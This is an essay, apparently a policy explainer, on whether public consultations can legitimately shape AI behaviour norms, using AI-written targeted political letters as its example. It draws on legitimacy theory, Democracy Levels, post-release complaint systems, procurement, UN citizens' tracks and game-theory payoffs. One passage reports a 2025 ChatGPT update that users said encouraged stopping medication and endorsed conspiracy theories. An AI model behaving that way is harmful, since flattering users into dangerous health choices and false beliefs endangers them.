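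The choice of test cases matters just as much. A model that passes when asked to write a speech for a national election might fail when asked for one for a village council, or when the same request is in Polish instead of English. A developer could also train its model on the published requests without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Organisers can guard against this by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly.

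Using models as judges adds another source of error. Suppose a judge correctly grades 90% of good responses and 90% of bad ones. If one model follows the criteria in 95% of cases and another in 75%, their measured scores would be 86% and 70%, which shrinks a 20-point difference to 16. The error could be worse if the judge is less accurate in some languages than in others. A model might then seem to behave badly in Swahili only because the judge misgraded its responses. Before publishing a comparison between countries, organisers should have local people grade a sample of the responses and check how often the judge's grades match theirs.

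## Can a consultation be legitimate without a global authority?

Suppose that 70% of people in a well-run worldwide consultation say assistants should add a caveat to the speech for Candidate X. Supporters might claim that developers now have a duty to obey, or only that they have a good reason to add the caveat, which stronger reasons could outweigh. Most organisers need only the second claim, though critics of global consultations often attack the first.

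Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and if the people subject to the rules have *content-independent* reasons to comply. Such reasons apply regardless of a rule's content. For example, someone who agreed to a club's rules when she joined has a reason to follow even the silly ones.

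A developer that never agreed to follow a consultation's result has no reason to obey it simply because it is the result. But the developer can still learn from it what people who would live with the rule want, and why. If patients tell a doctor that his leaflet is confusing, he has a reason to rewrite it, although they have no authority over him. A developer can also weigh the reasons that come from two consultations with opposite results, even though it couldn't obey both.

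A developer that makes only the modest claim still has obligations to the people it consults. If it asks 10,000 people for their views and then ignores them without explanation, it has wasted their time and probably misled them about why it asked.

### Who has a claim to be asked?

The usual argument for asking people everywhere is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). The neighbour who receives a manipulative letter should therefore have a say, even if he lives in another country.

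It is hard to find the people a rule will affect before the rule exists, and the principle is also circular. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. Suppose the rule is about whether AI assistants may write targeted campaign letters. Campaign consultants would probably allow the letters, and the rule would then mostly affect voters. Voters might forbid them, in which case it would mostly affect consultants.

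The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circularity in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on many questions means nearly everyone alive. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but points out that the principle then can't set boundaries, which was its original purpose.

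*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower version of the principle, which includes people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applied to a developer, this would exclude people whom only far-fetched decisions could affect, but it would still include voters almost everywhere, since campaigners can foreseeably use an assistant to write to them.

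An unbounded public is a serious problem for a vote but a much smaller one for a survey, because a random sample of 1,000 people is about as precise for eight billion people as for eight million. Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that an ideal democracy could include an unlimited range of people but should still limit what they can decide. A worldwide public could help choose the persuasion norm, for instance, without gaining the power to take away a minority's political rights.

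It is less clear whether everyone's answer should count equally. If people's interests entitle them to take part, those with more at stake might deserve more influence. For example, a voter in a close election where campaigns send many machine-written letters has more at stake than someone in a country where campaigns don't use them. Publishing the answers of heavily affected groups separately would show developers how those answers differ from the rest, without giving anyone extra votes.

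Not every norm needs a global consultation. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) say the case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Targeted political letters plausibly meet all three conditions, but the default tone of an assistant's replies doesn't.

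### A standard for institutions with no world state above them

Buchanan and Keohane argue that bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without being governments, don't have to be democratic in the way that states do. Their reason is that there is no worldwide public that agrees on what it should decide together and regularly discusses it. They also don't require institutions to be fully just, because people disagree about justice and an imperfect institution may be needed to make progress towards it.

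Buchanan and Keohane's alternative, the Complex Standard, starts with the continuing consent of democratic states. An institution should also avoid serious injustices, provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and follow its own procedures and goals. It should give outsiders the information and public reasons they need to challenge its policies, its aims and who it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane treat these as presumptions rather than a strict checklist, so strength on one can sometimes make up for weakness on another.

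Comparing a developer to an international institution is useful, even though a developer isn't one. OpenAI's persuasion rule would do fairly well on public reasons, because the company explains the rule and has released data from its consultation. It would do badly on consent, because democratic states have not approved OpenAI's authority to set the rule worldwide. A consultation can help outsiders judge whether the rule benefits the people it affects, but it can't provide those states' consent.

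Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a consultation was fair, but they can easily see whether its organisers are withholding information. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where a buyer has good reason to suspect a fault if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Outsiders have similar reason to suspect a consultation whose organiser won't publish the questionnaire, response rate or rejected proposals.

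The political scientist Robert Dahl was more pessimistic. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he argued that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably can't be one. He saw such organisations as systems of bargaining between bureaucrats that citizens lacked the means to control. In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, in the same book, an economist found his pessimism convincing. He added that member states often differ enormously in population and are usually not all democracies, so it is unclear what governing them democratically would mean.

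Dahl's argument is a good reason not to call an online survey of 1,000 people "global democracy", because the label could make a company's decision seem to have an authority that no electorate gave it. It isn't a good reason to stop asking, though, because a survey can still be informative, just as a town can learn a lot from a public hearing about a new road without holding an election.

### Don't states already speak for their peoples?

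A diplomat might object that people already have representatives, since their governments send delegations to the UN's Dialogue. This objection is strongest when those governments are democratic. If Kenya's elected parliament passed a law on campaign letters that respected people's rights, a survey of 1,000 Kenyans should not override it, because voters can remove members of parliament but not survey respondents.

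The objection is much weaker for states that don't let their people speak freely. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. Suppose a repressive government asked developers to make assistants refuse to write speeches for opposition parties. That request wouldn't represent the people who might have voted for those parties.

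Defenders of state consent argue that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that requiring every state's consent gives tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states make up most of the membership of multilateral bodies, and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies.

Even a democratic government only roughly represents its citizens' views on how AI should behave. Polish voters probably elected their government for reasons unrelated to AI, and a ministry decides what the Polish delegate says. An American government also has little electoral reason to care how an American company's rule affects Kenyans, because Kenyans don't vote in American elections. A consultation could make the Kenyans' views known.

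Consultations are least reliable in countries where people have the least say, because respondents who fear their government may give safe answers. Organisers should report that they don't know what people in those countries think, rather than substitute the government's position.

### Deferring to people chosen by lot

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving mini-publics the power to decide would mean asking everyone else to defer blindly. Members of an assembly learn and change their minds, but people outside it have not heard the same arguments and cannot hold the assembly accountable.

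During a weekend of discussion at Stanford's 2023 forum, a majority of Spanish participants came to favour human-like chatbots. If a developer had then claimed that the Spanish public had chosen them, many Spaniards who did not take part could fairly have objected that they had made no such choice.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who favours assemblies chosen by lot, has replied that elected parliaments depend on much the same deference. Most voters don't follow their debates closely either. In her 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she also recommends combining citizens' assemblies with referendums where possible, which would let people who weren't chosen vote too.

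Landemore is right that every large democracy relies on deference. But voters can remove a parliament at the next election, whereas an assembly's members don't face re-election. Lafont's objection is therefore strong against a global assembly that makes binding rules, but weaker if the assembly only gives reasons to a developer, because outsiders can read and reject them. Lafont herself sees a role for mini-publics in prompting wider public debate.

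Some political scientists object more broadly that random selection and deliberation neglect the lasting groups on which democracy depends. People form many of their political views in parties, unions, religious communities and campaigns. These groups bargain repeatedly, and the losers keep taking part because they may win next time. Strangers who meet for a few weeks can't build that kind of relationship.

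The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States show what a lasting public can do. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate about a new allocation algorithm, but had to share it with patients and donor families. The participants disagreed about what was fair and took about a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. An assembly might have recommended a rule much sooner, but its members would not have stayed to defend or revise it.

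Relying only on organised groups would repeat the problem with the submissions to the UN, which came mostly from people with a position to advance. A random sample can show how common a view is, but organised groups outlast the consultation, so they can notice when a developer ignores the result and keep pressing the developer on it. Consultations on persuasion should therefore give election monitors, campaigners and minority organisations a formal chance to challenge the briefing and respond to the findings, without letting them choose the participants.

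### When a company does the asking

A company that convenes a consultation can choose the question, interpret the answers and veto whatever it dislikes. It might ask how its assistant should write political speeches without asking whether the assistant should write them at all. If people then say the speeches should carry a caveat, the company can say the public supports its product, although nobody had the chance to object to it.

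Rose (2026), who worked at Meta when it set up its forums with Stanford, is unusually clear about the commercial motive for consultation. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, he argues that public input can bring AI closer to society's expectations, ease anxiety and increase adoption. A good consultation might do all of this, but the aims conflict when people want something that would reduce adoption. A company interested mainly in adoption would then have a reason to ask a question that avoids this conflict.

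Rose also says public input rebuilds trust. His main example is Taiwan, where the former digital minister Audrey Tang credits new tools and changes in government with raising trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. This is weak evidence that consultation builds trust, because Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and won praise for its response to Covid-19 in 2020. Even if consultation does build trust, a company could gain trust it doesn't deserve.

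A veto isn't always self-serving, though. OpenAI rejected its participants' wish for more tailored political content, even though accepting it would have let its product do more. The suspicion that a company consults people for publicity is a reason to examine what it did with their answers, rather than to assume that it asked in bad faith.

Landemore accepts many of these worries but still thinks AI companies may be best placed to start a global deliberation. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and she argues that no government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once. She believes time may be too short to build a better process first.

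Landemore's plan has three stages. AI models would first consult people around the world and produce a draft within months, with results broken down by region. People would then discuss the draft online, correcting the models' reasoning. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, change or replace the draft. She admits the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected.

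The comparison is less encouraging than she suggests. The United States Constitution came into force in 1789, but American women waited until 1920 for an amendment protecting their right to vote. That correction also depended on a procedure for amending the constitution and on women being able to organise and persuade people who could already vote. People left out of a company's consultation have no amendment procedure. Meanwhile, the company can train models on the first draft, and people may get used to it.

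Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control a process they started. That would help, although the UN takes its authority partly from repressive states. Companies should also pay for the later stages in advance and let an independent body set the questions and publish the results. If they won't do this before the first stage begins, there is little reason to trust them to give up control later.

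### Would experts choose better rules?

A developer could avoid these difficulties by asking moral philosophers or other experts to choose its norms. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare this approach with public input. They begin with the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality, so nobody can simply prove that a norm is correct. Supporters of public input hope to justify norms politically instead, by giving everyone affected by a norm a say in it.

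One argument for public input is that it produces better norms. People may know their own interests better than experts do, and a large group may be wiser than a small one. Condorcet's *jury theorem* supports the second idea under strict conditions. If 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. With 1,001 people, the chance is above 99.9%.

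The theorem can also count against the public. If each person's chance of being right is only 45%, a majority of the 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding people lowers that chance further. The theorem can also support relying on experts, since a majority of 11 experts who are each right 70% of the time would be right about 92% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with doubts about whether moral questions have one.

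The other main argument is that letting experts choose would force their values on people. Steingrüber and Baum think its supporters must show that an AI system's norms can coerce users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that public participation would justify it, and that experts could not avoid it or justify it another way.

Suppose an assistant refuses to write a speech for Candidate X. The refusal hardly coerces the user if he can easily write the speech himself or use another assistant. It would be more coercive if every campaign depended on one system. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest that keeping several differently designed systems available could prevent much of the coercion without any public vote.

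Like market competition, this helps users but not the people who receive the results. Having a choice of assistants even helps a campaigner find one that will write a manipulative letter. The best argument for public input on persuasion is therefore that voters can't opt out of the effects of other people's choices, whether or not the norm coerces anyone.

Experts could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule, *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be right. Suppose experts give a 60% chance to a theory on which writing a targeted letter scores 10, and a 40% chance to one on which it scores −20. Refusing scores 0 on both. The expected score for writing the letter is:

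> 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

The assistant should then refuse to write the letter, even though the theory that favours writing it is more likely to be right. If the −20 were −10, the total would be +2 and the assistant should write it. The rule is clear, but someone has to choose the theories, probabilities and scores, and voters could reasonably object to those choices.

Public procedures face a similar difficulty. Steingrüber and Baum note that voting and deliberation rest on moral assumptions that some people might reject, such as that everyone should have an equal vote. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on something too vague to guide an assistant. Neither problem is a reason to prefer experts, who would also have to justify how they were chosen and how they settle their own disagreements.

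Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining the two approaches in at least some cases. For the persuasion norm, members of the public could list the considerations that matter to them, and experts in ethics and elections could add any they had missed. The public could then judge how much weight to give each.

### How much power did OpenAI share?

The word "democratic" can describe anything from a comment box to a binding vote. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels distinguish these by how much of a decision an organisation has handed over, using rules on AI persuasion as an example.

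| Level | What the public process can do | What happens to a rule on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes it alone |
| 1 | Inform the company | The company interprets the public's recommendations |
| 2 | Write a specific decision | The rule takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Make a binding decision | The company must adopt the rule if it is feasible |
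| 4 | Start automatically under agreed conditions | A new model, for example, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Control how and when such processes happen | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to revise the rule |

OpenAI's 2025 exercise belongs at level 1, because the company chose the cases, drafted the changes and decided which ones to adopt. The exercise led to precise new wording, but it doesn't qualify as level 2 because participants didn't write or approve that wording and OpenAI made no commitment to adopt a proposal by default.

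This matches how Ovadya and colleagues rate similar exercises. They place Meta's forums at level 1 and say that Anthropic's public constitution arguably moved the company from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic's exercise could have reached level 2 if the company had set a procedure in advance for editing and accepting the public's principles.

To reach level 2 on persuasion, OpenAI could let participants vote on the final wording and promise to adopt any rule that wins, say, 60% support, unless it violates a published list of limits. The company could still ban tailored political content because of the risk of mass manipulation, but it would have to state that limit before seeing the answers, so it couldn't invent a reason to reject an unwelcome result.

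A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether a process is representative, informed and hard to manipulate, whether the organisation can carry out the decision, and whether the public trusts the process. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. OpenAI's 2025 sample left out people who couldn't read English, so giving its participants a binding vote on a worldwide rule would have transferred power without making the rule much more representative.

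### Objecting after release

Even a binding vote before release can't reveal all the effects a norm will have in practice. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that democratic consent has to continue as long as someone exercises power. People therefore need a way to object to an AI system after its release and, if necessary, withdraw their consent.

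In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. The complaints worked without any formal procedure, but Dai and colleagues think this was partly luck, because many users noticed the problem and examples of it spread easily on social media. A fault that affected only Swahili-speaking voters might not attract as much attention.

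One proposed system would collect individual reports about an AI system, look for patterns and act on them. It resembles the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. A single report there rarely proves much, but an unusual number of similar reports can prompt an investigation. Analysis of such reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated among younger men.

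Suppose a million requests for political campaign writing normally lead to about 100 complaints about manipulation. The number would usually vary between about 80 and 120 by chance. If it rose to 500 after the developer released a new model, the developer should investigate. The increase wouldn't prove that the model was at fault, because a news story could also have encouraged people to complain.

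People who receive letters must be able to report them too, but they will rarely have the conversation that produced a letter or know which assistant the campaign used. A reporting system that only accepts chat transcripts would exclude the people the persuasion norm is meant to protect. A developer running the system can investigate and fix faults quickly but may ignore embarrassing reports, while an outside organisation can apply pressure but has less information.

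Complaints can't replace a survey, because the people who complain are self-selected. They also don't amount to withdrawing consent if the developer is free to ignore them. But a developer could agree in advance to hold a new consultation, with a fresh sample, if complaints rose above a certain level. Someone who had never heard of the original consultation could then help to reopen the question by reporting a letter.

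## Can the results take effect without an enforcer?

A consultation can have *uptake*, meaning a traceable change in a rule, law or product that results from it, without a global enforcer. Developers sometimes act on what the public tells them, and governments, large customers and rival companies can put pressure on them. But a developer that promises to reopen a question when complaints rise could withdraw the promise a year later, and no global governing body could stop it.

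Companies rarely publish what they had planned before a consultation, so it is often hard to tell whether the consultation led to a change, as with OpenAI's policy on erotica. A company should at least name a specific change and the consultation result that prompted it.

| Route to a change in AI behaviour | Where it can fail | Best documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to respond in public | The developer never replies | OpenAI met participants in 2023 |
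| Change to a product or model specification | The company doesn't say what it changed | OpenAI's 2025 wording on political content |
| National or EU law | Ministers or parliament weaken the proposals | None from a cross-border consultation |
| Public procurement | The developer sells the government a separate version | None |
| Technical standards | The standard covers management, not behaviour | British standards for AI in schools |
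| UN forums | Results have no formal way into negotiations | None |

### A promise to reply

A developer gives up little by replying publicly to a consultation. OpenAI agreed to do so in 2023, when it became the "committed audience" for a consultation described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. Over two weeks in June, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public and added their own. Their top-ranked statement was about avoiding too much reliance on systems that even researchers don't fully understand. Six participants then discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable.

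The Project made six recommendations, including tests for overreliance and evidence that companies enforce their usage policies. OpenAI had agreed to attend the roundtable, consider the report and respond to it. The Project's account includes no response, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

Another recommendation was to create forums where the public could influence AI. OpenAI has since held consultations of its own, but it had announced its Democratic Inputs programme in May 2023, before this consultation began. The recommendation therefore can't have led to the programme, although it may have encouraged OpenAI to continue.

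American federal agencies generally have to answer significant public comments on a proposed rule, and a court can overturn the rule if they don't. No court can make an AI developer do the same, but a developer could promise to publish, by a fixed date, whether it accepts, rejects or defers each recommendation, and why. OpenAI did some of this in 2025 when it explained why it refused to allow more tailored political content. A fixed date also helps journalists, who can easily spot a missed deadline but can't tell whether a company has "considered" a report.

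### What companies changed after Stanford's forums

Meta's clearest example of acting on a consultation comes from its forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer creators on its Horizon platform *mute assist*, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. If Meta's account is accurate, this is good evidence that it used the results, but they concern the behaviour of human users rather than AI assistants.

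Meta has been vaguer about chatbots. When the results of the 2023 forum came out, Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* said that the company's teams had been reviewing them. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with guiding features such as notifications about AI activity, informing the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helping a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents.

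A neutral default is a behaviour norm, so the public may have influenced how Meta's AI systems behave. But "neutral" could refer to politics, personality or tone, and Meta doesn't say what the old or new default is, so an outsider checking the claim wouldn't know what to test.

Meta's summary of the results on memory also leaves out the condition that users be able to delete their past conversations. It reports overwhelming agreement that chatbots should use those conversations as long as users are aware of it, but the proposal that won large majorities in all four countries included both conditions. Meta mentions elsewhere that participants wanted controls, so it may have respected the deletion condition in practice.

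The changes Meta reports fit easily with its plans for personalised products. A better test would be whether it acts on a result that could drive users away. For example, roughly three-quarters of participants supported limiting chatbots to friendship, but Meta doesn't say in its account what it did about that.

After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it acts on results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Yet on its page about the forum, Meta names no resulting product change and calls the findings a helpful perspective on attitudes to personalised AI.

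The companies in the Industry-Wide Forum have been no more specific. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the discussions underlined the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman of Meta said feedback makes technology serve people better. Neither named anything their company would do differently, and participants have no way to know whether the companies made changes without announcing them.

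A joint forum could still make it easier for companies to adopt commercially risky changes. If one company required approval before every purchase by an AI agent, it might lose customers to a more convenient rival. If all six required it, that risk would be smaller. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies, and the participating companies could agree beforehand to adopt any safeguard that wins a large majority.

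### When the sponsor can make law

Unlike the Global Assembly, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a sponsor with legal power. President Emmanuel Macron's government asked 150 people, chosen by lot, how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation.

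The convention presented 149 proposals in June 2020. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* reasonably treats the convention as an example of how to turn a long-term target into concrete policies. But Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour, and ministers and parliament then weakened many others.

How many of the convention's proposals France adopted depends on whether weakened versions count. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes. If measures like this count, the government can claim that it acted on a clear majority of the proposals. Critics who count only those it adopted unchanged put the figure at 15 of the 149, or around a tenth.

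The difference between partial and full adoption could matter even more for norms about how AI systems behave. Suppose an assembly recommended that AI assistants refuse to tailor political letters to individual voters, but parliament banned only letters that contain false statements. A minister could call this partial adoption, even though an assistant could still write a truthful letter that plays on a particular voter's fears.

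Cambridge, Massachusetts, had an easier task in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board recommended safeguards rather than a ban, and its recommendations shaped the city's rules. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits those rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, although having Harvard and MIT nearby presumably helped too.

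Cambridge asked a narrow question about an activity it could regulate, and the board's answer resembled what leading scientists had already proposed. So the council didn't have to choose between its citizens and the experts. France asked for changes across its whole economy, so many industries and ministries had reasons to resist.

No national or EU law on AI behaviour seems to have come from a cross-border consultation. Even Belgium's national assembly on AI met too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. It took place in early 2024, after EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023.

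Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) accepts that the 2021 Global Assembly's declaration had no effect and blames political decision-makers. The French case supports partly blaming them. But organisers can improve the chances that the results take effect by asking a narrow question early enough and agreeing with the sponsor on what will count as adoption.

### What governments buy and what standards require

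Governments can influence AI behaviour without passing a law. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) points out that procurement and technical standards already govern AI, though unevenly. A ministry that buys an AI assistant for its staff can specify how the assistant should behave, and a standard can give many buyers the same specification.

A consultation in British schools is the best example of this so far. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a project that gave teachers a toolkit for classroom discussions about AI. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and they stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies reports that the project led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. He works for Connected by Data, which was involved in the project, so an account from the department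 would be stronger evidence. The consultation was national, but other governments could copy the method.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a much larger version for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three model constitutions from drafts by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would assess the drafts. Companies could ignore the council's choices but would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions.

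This gives the public real influence without forcing any developer to take part. Frazier also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the government's standard. But he accepts that developers could still offer models trained to different standards. A developer could sell federal agencies a model trained on an approved constitution while campaigns kept using another. For targeted political letters, the version campaigns buy matters far more than the one civil servants use.

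The council would also represent only Americans. Several governments could instead hold consultations in their own countries and put the norms shared across the results into their contracts. A small country might have little influence alone, but developers would have more reason to listen to twenty such countries buying on the same terms. Nobody appears to have tried this with norms from a public consultation.

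Technical standards often cover how a company manages AI rather than what its products do. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. A developer could meet those requirements and still let its assistant write manipulative letters.

A behavioural standard would need a test, such as requiring an assistant to refuse at least 98% of a hidden set of requests for manipulative letters while accepting at least 95% of requests for ordinary speeches. Engineers could write the requests and measure the results, and a consultation could help choose the percentages. Governments could then use the results in contracting, much as outsiders can already use Weval's public criteria to compare models. No international standard of this kind appears to have come from a public consultation.

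### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The UN's Dialogue can't make rules, but it could bring public views to governments that can. The *Citizens' Track on AI* is a campaign for a formal way to do this. More than 50 people attended its first meeting in March 2026, according to Connected by Data. Its organisers launched it in Geneva on 7 July, the second day of the Dialogue. Connected by Data (2026) lists the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Geneva Graduate Institute among the launch's co-organisers.

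The campaign's main idea is the *docking point*, a set place in an official process for the results of public deliberation. In his May submission to the UN, Davies gave two examples: input into the agenda and time on the main programme. He also wanted a way for citizens to learn how their contributions had affected the Dialogue.

The Dialogue could invite community assemblies in Kenya, Poland and elsewhere to discuss targeted letters used for political persuasion. A joint assembly could compare their reasons and present its conclusions before governments finished their own talks. The UN would then report what it had done with those conclusions. The results wouldn't bind OpenAI, but Kenyan officials could cite them when negotiating a contract or drafting a law.

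In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies and colleagues (2026) ask political leaders to create docking points, funders to pay for both local and transnational deliberation, and practitioners to produce good materials for it. They say participation can break geopolitical and corporate gridlock. The Global Assembly shows that ordinary people can deliberate across borders, but that is weak evidence that they can break a deadlock between governments. Iswe, which published the white paper, is trying to establish a permanent global assembly.

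On 31 July the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for the next Dialogue, which it described as practical steps to support a citizens' track. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published the same day with recommendations from five civil-society coalitions, also called for more inclusive Dialogues. The Citizens' Track has since begun designing a toolkit for community assemblies without waiting for the UN's permission.

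The UN has given no known official response to the July recommendations. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* lists the campaign's activities but doesn't mention one. The nearest thing to official engagement came earlier in July, when the Dialogue's co-chairs spoke at a session that the Global Network Initiative describes. The session was part of a larger meeting that the Citizens' Track had helped coordinate. The UN Innovation Network's abstract of the co-chairs' summary supports engagement with many kinds of stakeholders but doesn't mention a citizens' track.

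New co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea took over in October 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the common understandings they must negotiate among governments will feed into a UN review in September 2027. Citizens' assemblies would need to report before governments settle the text, but both global climate assemblies finished their work after the conferences they were linked to.

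The main risk is that the Dialogue becomes a well-attended event that everyone then ignores. Shortly before the first one, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argued in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that this could happen without a regular reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. They suggested learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members regularly examine one another's human rights records. In a similar review of AI, Kenya could ask the United States what it had done about American assistants that write manipulative letters to Kenyan voters. Kenya couldn't compel an answer, but other governments would notice if the United States didn't give one.

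### Is slowing AI a stag hunt?

None of these routes solves the problem of competition. A developer may agree with the public about a norm but fear that a rival will gain by ignoring it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in the debate over how fast companies should develop the most capable AI systems.

AI companies compete with one another, and so do the governments of the United States and China. Landemore and Tang see the two rivalries as linked, because American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down. But Landemore and Tang don't think the solution has to be a world authority that forces everyone to slow down. They compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game theory problem based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

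In the stag hunt story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so they chase hares only if they doubt that the others will stay. For AI, the stag stands for developing it slowly enough to make it safe, and the hare stands for the lead that one company or country could gain by racing ahead.

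Suppose two companies face these payoffs, where a higher number is better for the company making the choice:

| The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. Holding back is rational if 4*p* ≥ 3, so the company has to be at least 75% confident that its rival will hold back.

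This becomes much harder with more companies. With six companies, each has to rely on the other five. If they act independently and each holds back with probability *q*, all five do so with probability *q*⁵. Holding back is then rational only if *q*⁵ ≥ 0.75, which requires *q* to be at least about 94%. If *q* were 90%, the chance that all five held back would be only 59%.

Assuming that companies choose independently may be too pessimistic. They watch one another and respond to the same news, so they may all hold back or all race. If the other five always made the same choice, 75% confidence in them as a group would be enough.

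Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness that everyone finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which could provide some verification. But Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival would trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. They look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

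An assembly could make the thresholds more credible because its members would have no stake in any company's success. They would still depend on technical evaluators to find out what a company was doing. Members from repressive states might be unable to speak freely, so neither the US nor the Chinese government would necessarily trust the assembly's judgement.

The argument also depends on the payoffs. If racing while a rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so no assurance would be enough. President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), suggests that he sees the payoffs this way. American voters may disagree. In five national polls, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast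 or should slow down, though each poll worded its question differently.

Anthropic has said that an effective slowdown would probably be good, as Observer notes. That fits a stag hunt but doesn't prove the company is in one, because a company that planned to race would also gain from persuading its rivals to hold back and might say the same thing.

### Would assurance work for behaviour norms?

Competition over behaviour norms may be less like a stag hunt. If one assistant refuses to write targeted political letters, campaigns can move to another. A developer might then prefer to write the letters while its rival refuses:

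| The developer's choice | Rival refuses | Rival writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |
| Write them | 5 | 1 |

A developer gains one point more by writing the letters than by refusing, whatever its rival does, yet both developers would be better off if both refused. Trust alone can't solve this *prisoner's dilemma*, because a developer that fully trusted its rival to refuse would still gain by writing the letters.

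But outsiders can test an assistant's behaviour more easily than they can see how fast a company is training its next model. Suppose testers have an 80% chance of catching a developer that writes the letters, and a developer that is caught loses 2 points through lost customers and a worse reputation. The expected loss is 1.6, which reduces the payoffs for writing the letters from 5 and 1 to 3.4 and −0.6. Refusing is now better whatever the rival does. Any expected loss above 1 would have this effect, and no global authority would have to impose it.

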